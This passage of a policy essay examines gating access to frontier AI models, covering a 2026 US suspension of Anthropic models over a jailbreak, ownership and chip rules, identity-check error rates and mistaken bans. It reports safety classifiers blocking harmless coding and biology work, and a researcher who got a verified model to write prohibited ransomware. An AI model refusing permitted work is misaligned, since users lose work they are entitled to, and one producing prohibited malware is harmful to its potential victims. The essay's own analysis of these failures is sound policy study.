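Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, developers could release almost nothing, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. That seems right if any jailbreak counts. The policy would be less restrictive if the government acted only on jailbreaks above an agreed level of severity, but no such standard existed in June.

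Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed by 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed by 16 June. They worried that developers would remove abilities defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and hacking groups kept theirs.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his second letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

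In practice, this made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 again, but employees of unlisted companies could not, even if they were American. This rule is much easier to apply, because the provider only has to recognise about 100 customers and can leave them to know their own staff.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick's stated reason was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic listed several steps of its own:

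- a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases
- earlier access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards
- prompt reports to the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research.

It isn't clear which of these the government required. None of them is a nationality check, so a similar order could force another complete shutdown. The government also kept some influence over Mythos 5 after lifting the controls. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about restoring access for its other Glasswing partners, including the international ones.

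Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would help an operator decide when a failure justifies suspending access, though it would be more credible if the companies it affects weren't the only ones writing it.

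The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests are now blocked.

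Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it changed the classifier behind those blocks and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The blocks were in place before the government's order, so they aren't evidence of the order's effects. The August improvement also doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the new coding problem.

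### What the suspension cost, and whether it helped

The suspension affected people the government had given no reason for excluding. American companies lost a tool they had built into their products, and security teams in allied countries lost it too. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the court to strike down the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

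The benefit of the suspension is harder to establish. If Anthropic's tests are right, it barely limited access to the capability described in Amazon's report, because a misuser could have got the same capability from another model that day. Displacement for that capability could therefore have been close to 100%.

The suspension would have prevented more harm if someone had been about to find a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of attacks). Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but the model had been public for only three days before the shutdown, so the lack of reports is a poor guide to what attackers would have found in the next 18 days. The case is good evidence about how a nationality rule works in practice, but very weak evidence about whether it reduces misuse.

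### Rules about country and ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic have long restricted access by location, and each publishes a list of the countries where it offers its services. China is on neither list. A Chinese company can get around a location rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic partly closed this gap by refusing service to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions.

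An ownership rule addresses the risk of state coercion better than a nationality rule because it targets organisations instead of individual citizens. It also lets the provider make one decision per company instead of one per employee.

A 50% ownership threshold is easy to avoid. A restricted investor with 49% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors may control a company that passes. Indirect ownership also needs a clear definition. Suppose a restricted parent owns 60% of one firm, which owns 60% of another. The parent controls both, but its economic share in the second is only 36%. An operator that multiplies the shares would admit the second firm, while one that looks at control would refuse it.

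People evade these rules through proxy services and resellers, as in the cases described earlier. There is no evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic has also accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of systematically querying its models to copy their capabilities.

Not everyone who gets round access restrictions is dangerous. Most of the state-linked research efforts that Anthropic examined were ordinary civilian science. If that sample is typical, tighter enforcement would mainly stop harmless research, although stopping a few of the other projects could matter a great deal.

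### The chip rule of November 2026

In November the US government applied an ownership test to computing power, through a rule covering data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips subject to US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

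According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company that is based in China or another restricted country, or whose ultimate parent is. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The government counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't stay under the limit by splitting its work between them.

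The rule relies on the data centre's know-your-customer checks, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of them, including who directly or indirectly owns the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre won't provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This presumption gives suppliers a reason to insist on getting the information.

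The rule avoids the main fault of the June order. The government published the test, allowed a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, and applied it only to customers large enough to justify the work. However, the rule is aimed mainly at companies that rent computing power on a large scale. It does little about the misuser in the invented example, who needs an account with an AI provider rather than hundreds of chips.

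### Admission by organisation

A developer can also begin by giving no one access, then add organisations one at a time. This lets it examine each one closely and withdraw access quickly from a small group. Anthropic has expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a similar release that another developer made at the US government's request. The developer announced on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, and it had told the government who they were. It called the restriction a short-term step and expected broader access within weeks. Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but the details match OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had previously complained that government reviews of its model were not sustainable.

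There is a good argument for admitting large software companies first, because a few well-chosen organisations can protect many others. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, including those that never had access to the model.

The argument doesn't cover systems that only their owners can fix. A hospital may run old equipment or custom software that no large vendor will check for flaws. The United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals, thirty times the number of organisations in Glasswing. Small open-source projects have a similar problem if nobody in the programme depends on their code. These groups may need the most help, yet they are the least likely to know someone at an AI company.

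*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, by what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it falls outside them. It says the June shutdown showed allied countries how suddenly they could lose access, and warns that they may turn to open-weight models or try to build their own. If they did, the US government would have less control over what their users can do.

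An operator could deal with some of this by publishing its criteria and reserving places for small organisations, perhaps using a lottery to choose among those that pass the security checks. A lottery would also show those not chosen that nobody had judged them dangerous.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Criterion | How anyone verified it | Speed | Who lost or lacked access | Evidence of benefit |
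|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order of 12 June** | Nationality and residence | Anthropic had no reliable way | Under five hours | Everyone | No measure of misuse prevented; other models offered the reported capability |
| **US list of 26 June (Mythos 5)** | Named organisation | Government list | Two weeks after the shutdown | Everyone outside about 100 organisations | Restored some defensive work; effect on misuse unknown |
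| **Anthropic's ownership rule** | Majority ownership from an unsupported region | Company ownership | Standing rule | Subsidiaries of such companies, wherever they operate | None published |
| **US chip rule of November** | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | Data centre's customer checks | 90-day transition | Large customers tied to restricted countries, unless licensed | Too recent |
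| **Project Glasswing** | Selection by Anthropic | Review of each organisation | Expansion in stages | Organisations not selected | Head start for defenders; effect on misuse unknown |
| **First release of GPT-5.6 Sol** | Selection by the developer, with names shared with the government | List of partners | From the first day | Everyone else, for a planned period of weeks | None published |

### What US law allows

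The June order rested on a disputed reading of export law. Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown notes that no government had used the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud generally isn't an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the same reasoning covers AI models, because users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's files.

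The government's best reply is that distillation could make access to a model nearly as good as a copy of it. The essay responds that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison helps Anthropic's side, although distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. No court settled the question, because Legion LegalTech dropped its case.

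The November rule didn't settle it either, since it controls chips and the computing power they provide. It did change the law on cloud services. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power wasn't subject to export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance. BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it was unsure whether it already had the authority. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also formally removed an earlier export control on advanced AI model files.

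US cloud providers may also face a general duty to identify their foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finalised it by mid-2025. The November rule is narrower because it covers large amounts of computing power and restricted countries, and puts much of the burden on chip suppliers and foreign data centres.

For new models, the government relies mainly on an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The threshold for which models are covered is classified.

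Developers may not feel free to refuse the voluntary route. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the June order, and said that no such review was required. Four House members from both parties had asked in a letter whether Commerce skipped legally required steps before controlling an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

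The European Union has a more open procedure. The published text of the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them.

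## Finding, measuring and repairing wrongful exclusion

When the US government tested five commercial identity checks on real people, the best one wrongly rejected about 1 in 10. In the invented example, a whole gate wrongly stops only 1 in 50, so a real gate could exclude far more legitimate users than calculated earlier. An operator may never hear from the people it refuses, but it can estimate how many were legitimate by re-examining a random sample of refusals.

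A legitimate user may lose access, or never get it, because:

- they have no document that the provider accepts
- the document or face check fails
- they can't prove their profession
- the review takes too long
- safeguards still block work that the provider has approved
- the provider bans them by mistake
- they don't want to hand over personal data.

There are good figures for some of these and only anecdotes for others.

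### Missing documents

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, which leaves roughly 400 million adults at most. Few of them are likely to apply for a restricted security tool, so lacking ID probably causes only a small share of wrongful exclusions at a gate like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It would matter much more if providers required ID for ordinary use.

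The people affected are concentrated in a few places. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have an identity document, but in nine countries there, fewer than 70% do. In Niger, men are about 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

A backup check may exclude the same people as a document check. About 41% of adults without an identity document told World Bank surveyors that they can't buy a SIM card, so a backup that sends a code to the applicant's phone would exclude many of them too.

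There is no comparable count of security workers who lack the professional evidence that providers accept. Some can't qualify whatever evidence they have. Anthropic's Red Team tier, for example, is open only to organisations, so a penetration tester who works alone can't apply.

### Failed document and face checks

The best evidence on complete identity checks comes from a study by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people recruited across the United States. Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, and repeated this for five commercial products in random order. The researchers gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

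| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups whose rate differed by more than chance would explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Marmot** | 10.5% | None |
| **Badger** | 14.3% | None |
| **Wombat** | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| **Dingo** | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| **Hedgehog** | 53.1% | None |

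A product with "None" in the last column may still reject some groups noticeably more often than others. The researchers counted a product as equitable if every group's rate fell within a margin of the average, and for Marmot that margin ran from 6% to 15%. A group could be rejected 15% of the time, 43% more often than average, and the product would still pass. US federal guidelines are stricter, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software. They require face matching to reject fewer than 5% of genuine people, and no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. The margins in the GSA study are wide partly because some groups were small. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people.

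The rejection rates could be too low, because the results leave out people who gave up before trying all five products. They could also be too high as a guide to a real gate, where applicants who fail have a reason to try again. Participants had no such reason, because they never learned whether they had passed. If second attempts failed independently at Marmot's rate of 10.5%, only about 1% of people would fail twice. But if the cause were a worn licence or a poor camera, most people who failed once would fail again. Fatima and colleagues left the causes of failure to later work.

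The difference affects whether a gate is worthwhile. Suppose the example's check had Marmot's false-positive rate of 10.5% instead of 2%, and everyone it rejected gave up. The gate would no longer be worthwhile with a 20-day detection delay, because for every million applicants it would cost about $57.5 million and prevent about $48.5 million of harm.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got even worse results when it tested components separately and then combined them. A remote check needs software to validate the document, match the selfie to it, and confirm that the selfie shows a live person rather than a mask or a screen. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median of 3,024 combinations accepted only 46% of genuine users. SAIC sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the DHS official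 in charge also described poor results, telling Nextgov/FCW that only 5% of combinations let genuine people through at least 90% of the time (*DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025).

Combining components partly explains these results, because each one rejects some genuine people. If each of three steps independently passes 90% of genuine people, only 73% pass all three. The test also included combinations that perhaps no company sells, so the GSA figures are a better guide to complete products.

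Later DHS tests suggest that the document is the weakest part. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a trial of sixteen face-matching systems with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the minimum standards, but three failed to match more than half of genuine pairs.

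Document checks performed worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of seven systems rejected too many genuine documents, with rejection rates across the systems ranging from 0.6% to over 97%. The system that rejected nearly all the genuine documents still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so an operator can't assume that a check is secure because it turns many people away. The genuine documents came only from Maryland and California. An AI provider has to check documents from dozens of countries, which is probably harder.

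Face matching works much better under supervision. DHS tested the equipment at US airport checkpoints with more than 1,600 volunteers. It worked more than 99% of the time and took an average of 23 seconds, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The lowest success rate for any group was 98%, for Black volunteers. This suggests that many people who fail at home would pass with a good camera and someone to help them.

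### Waiting and blocked work

A review that ends next week excludes a defender who must fix a flaw today, even if the reviewer approves the application. One group in Anthropic's threat report attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days. A company that applied for access on the first day and waited two weeks would get it ten days after the attacks ended.

Waiting also affects nearly every applicant, not just those wrongly refused. Suppose each day of waiting costs an applicant $5. A two-week wait for the example's million applicants would then cost $70 million, seven times the $10 million cost of 20,000 wrongful refusals at $500 each.

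Published review targets leave out some of the delay. Anthropic says that users who reach its Mythos models through a cloud company get access about five business days after approval. A refused applicant must wait seven days before trying again, so an applicant whose two reviews each took two weeks would wait five weeks in all. An approved organisation can also lose access through a clerical mistake. If it exceeds its tier's limit on users in Anthropic's developer console, where every administrator counts as a user, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

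Approval doesn't guarantee that the model will do the approved work. Anthropic warns members of its programme that the model or its classifiers may still block permitted security tasks. It says it is trying to reduce these false positives but gives no figure for how often they occur.

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is a security researcher's first-hand account. In April 2026 he asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The safeguards blocked the request as a cyber violation. He applied to the verification programme and was approved a few days later, with a warning that writing ransomware was still prohibited. He then got the model to write it anyway. One person's experience can't establish an error rate, and Anthropic has since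 replaced that version of the programme. But the case shows that a gate can block harmless work and allow prohibited work for the same user, so blocking harmless work isn't evidence that a gate is strict enough.

### Mistaken bans

Anthropic's ban figures are the closest thing to a public record of mistaken bans at an AI company, though they cover its whole service rather than just the gated tiers. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about 4% of appeals. In the first half of 2026, the share was about 11%. It may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned different kinds of users.

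In early 2026, the number of people who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number banned. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. But it could easily be well above the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed, since some innocent users will have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

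Anthropic's appeals process may itself keep people out. Users have to log in with the banned account to reach the form, so someone who has lost control of the account may be unable to appeal. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline.

### What banks learned to do

Banks have refused customers over suspected financial crime for decades, and they often find it cheaper to drop a whole class of customers than to assess each one. Regulators call this de-risking. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk for money laundering, because those customers drew heavier regulatory scrutiny. The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous countries were among the most affected.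 It named profitability as the main reason for de-risking, and compliance costs as one influence on profitability.

Regulators punish banks for admitting criminals but hardly ever for refusing honest customers, so a bank can save money by closing honest customers' accounts. For example, a hypothetical money-transfer shop earns its bank $1,000 a year and costs $800 a year to monitor. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the shop launders money and the bank is fined $5 million adds an expected cost of $500. The bank would lose $300 a year by keeping the account, so it closes it, along with those of thousands of similar shops that have done nothing wrong. The closures cost the bank nothing, even though a shop may lose its whole business as a result.

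The same incentive leads banks to report too much. According to the Cato Institute, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut reports of large cash transactions by at least 30%, and found in 2001 that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement. Congress ordered another review in 2020. The institute concludes that these efforts failed, and predicts that AI companies would likewise flag every borderline case if they faced penalties for missing a risky customer.

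AI providers have so far faced a weaker form of this incentive, because no equivalent of the Bank Secrecy Act applies to them. Helton suggests that courts may change this if victims blame AI companies for attacks that their models accelerated. The June 2026 shutdown already showed the same imbalance, since Anthropic risked penalties if it kept serving foreigners, while a customer that lost access sued the government rather than Anthropic.

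Competition, however, discourages providers from blocking too much, because they lose paying customers when they do. For example, Anthropic helped a large group of users when it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks. A provider has less commercial reason to fix mistakes that affect a few hundred small applicants to a restricted tier, and those applicants most resemble the bank's money-transfer shops.

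Weak checks can also be costly. The GAO estimated that fraudsters took up to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Nextgov/FCW reports that one major cause was Congress's initial decision not to require documents under a new scheme for gig workers. An operator that finds many wrongful exclusions should therefore try to fix the check before abandoning it.

### The privacy objection

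Some legitimate users could pass a check but don't want to take one. The Cato Institute argues that broad KYC duties for AI would require companies to collect far more than names. A firm that describes its security work to a provider may reveal its product plans or its clients' unpatched flaws. Security researchers and journalists who know someone is cataloguing their questions may stop asking them, or move to foreign and open-weight models that no US company can monitor. Banks must keep some records for five years, and the institute expects regulators to want something similar for AI.

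Collecting identity documents creates a further risk, because thieves can use stolen identity data to pass other organisations' checks. Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*, testified for the GAO that agencies should assume criminals already have people's identity information. She also described suspected fraudulent accounts that had passed the identity check of Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service. A leak from one AI provider could therefore weaken every other identity check that accepts the same documents, and victims can't change their faces as they would a password.

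The Cato Institute wants governments to try heavier penalties, better enforcement and better security practices before they impose KYC duties. Better security would help against any attacker. But its essay also points out that US subpoenas carry little weight in some countries, and heavier penalties wouldn't deter attackers there either, which weakens the proposal.

The institute accepts identity checks when a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, so its disagreement with the existing security programmes is narrower than it first appears. A provider can answer much of the objection by checking identity only for a few dangerous capabilities. People who want help with an essay or ordinary code would then not need to show a passport. This doesn't help the security researchers who use those capabilities, whose prompts are the most sensitive and whom Anthropic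 generally requires to accept data retention.

Providers can also keep less data. Fatima and colleagues report that vendors in the GSA study had to delete all their data within 24 hours of each check. An operator could keep only the result of the check and a scrambled identifier, which would let it recognise the same document if someone used it again. It could still link accounts and enforce bans, but investigators would find it harder to check a disputed decision later.

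Some applicants could prove their qualifications without revealing who they are. A professional body could issue a digitally signed statement that the holder is an accredited tester, along with a code that stays the same each time the holder deals with a given provider. The provider could verify the signature, and ban the code if necessary, without learning the holder's name. After a serious incident, investigators could ask the professional body who held the code.

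This requires an issuer that people trust, and it moves the sensitive records to that issuer instead of eliminating them. It would also reach only some applicants at first. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital identity they can use for online transactions. In surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults said they had it.

### Estimating wrongful exclusion from a sample

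An operator can examine a small number of its refusals much more thoroughly than the original review did. It should pick the refusals at random, have new reviewers look at them, and seek evidence that the first decision didn't use, for example by calling the applicant's employer. Appeals are no substitute for a random sample, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't.

Suppose the reviewers examine 100 refusals and find that 90 of the applicants were legitimate. For a share p in a sample of n, the 95% range is approximately

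p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03, so between about 84% and 96% of all refusals were wrongful. If the operator refused 20,000 people, it wrongly refused between about 16,800 and 19,200 of them. Almost all of the million applicants are legitimate, so dividing those numbers by a million gives a false-positive rate between about 1.7% and 1.9%.

The other 10 people in the sample are probably legitimate too. In the invented example, only 1 refusal in 2,500 is correct, so a sample of 100 would usually contain no misusers. The reviewers most likely failed to clear these 10 because they had little evidence, as when an applicant is a new company with no public record. An operator should report the 10 as unresolved rather than as misusers, and treat 90% as the minimum share of refusals that were wrong.

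The range depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of refusals. Examining 400 refusals instead of 100 halves the range to 3 points either way. Anthropic could use the same method on its 11.4 million bans. If 5% of a random sample of 400 were mistaken, the total number of mistaken bans would be between about 330,000 and 810,000, which is far more informative than the number of successful appeals. The formula fails when every case in the sample comes out the same way. If all 100 sampled refusals were wrongful, the earlier rule for finding no cases applies in reverse, and at least 97% of all refusals were wrongful.

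The sample leaves out people who never finished their applications. The official who ran the DHS tests warned that legitimate users may give up if a check is difficult, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. The operator should also sample abandoned applications and ask the applicants why they stopped.

An operator should publish enough for outsiders to judge its errors:

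- applications, approvals, refusals and abandoned applications for each tier
- refusals by reason, with failed documents and faces counted separately from doubts about purpose
- failure rates by country, type of document and size of organisation
- the median waiting time, and the time within which 90% of applicants get a decision
- the share of permitted requests that safeguards block for approved users
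- removals, appeals, reversals and the time each appeal takes
- the estimated share of wrongful refusals, with the size of the sample.

Misusers can learn little from these totals about how to pass the checks. Very detailed breakdowns could reveal which documents are easiest to get accepted, so the operator may need to combine small categories. Anthropic already publishes total bans, appeals and reversals for its service as a whole.

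### Repairs and what they cost

**Alternative evidence** helps people who don't intend misuse but can't meet the standard requirements. The airport results suggest offering a supervised check to anyone whose selfie fails at home, although the applicant would have to travel and the provider would need staff. An employer or an established open-source project could also vouch for someone without an accepted accreditation. Misusers can also try each new route, so the operator should test it with fake applications before relying on it.

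**Human review** can correct many mistakes but may also undo correct refusals. Reviewing each of the example's 20,000 refusals for half an hour, at $50 an hour, would cost $500,000. If reviewers readmit 80% of the legitimate applicants, they avoid about $8 million in losses from wrongful exclusion. But with a 20-day detection delay, each misuser they readmit adds about $6 million of expected harm. The review is worthwhile only if they readmit fewer than about 15% of the 8 misusers whom the check stopped. An operator could let reviewers freely overturn refusals based on failed photographs, but require a second opinion before they overturn refusals based on doubts about purpose.

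Applicants can fix simple problems if they are told why they were refused. Telling them that a document was unreadable, or that the name on a certificate didn't match, takes almost no effort and reveals little that an attacker could use. If the account was refused because it resembled a known attacker's, giving the reason would help that attacker, so the operator might disclose it only to an independent reviewer.

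Appeal deadlines limit how long people wait for a decision, but meeting them requires staff. If each appeal took 15 minutes, those Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers. Setting a deadline without enough reviewers encourages rushed decisions, and automatically approving every late case would let misusers gain access by flooding the queue. The operator could set a short deadline for people who have lost existing access, since their work has stopped, and a longer one for new applicants.

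A lower access tier can serve refused applicants as well as those still under review, which reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal. The operator has to check that the tier is useful in practice. For example, a security defender who needs to confirm that a flaw is exploitable gains little if the tier's safeguards block every test of it.
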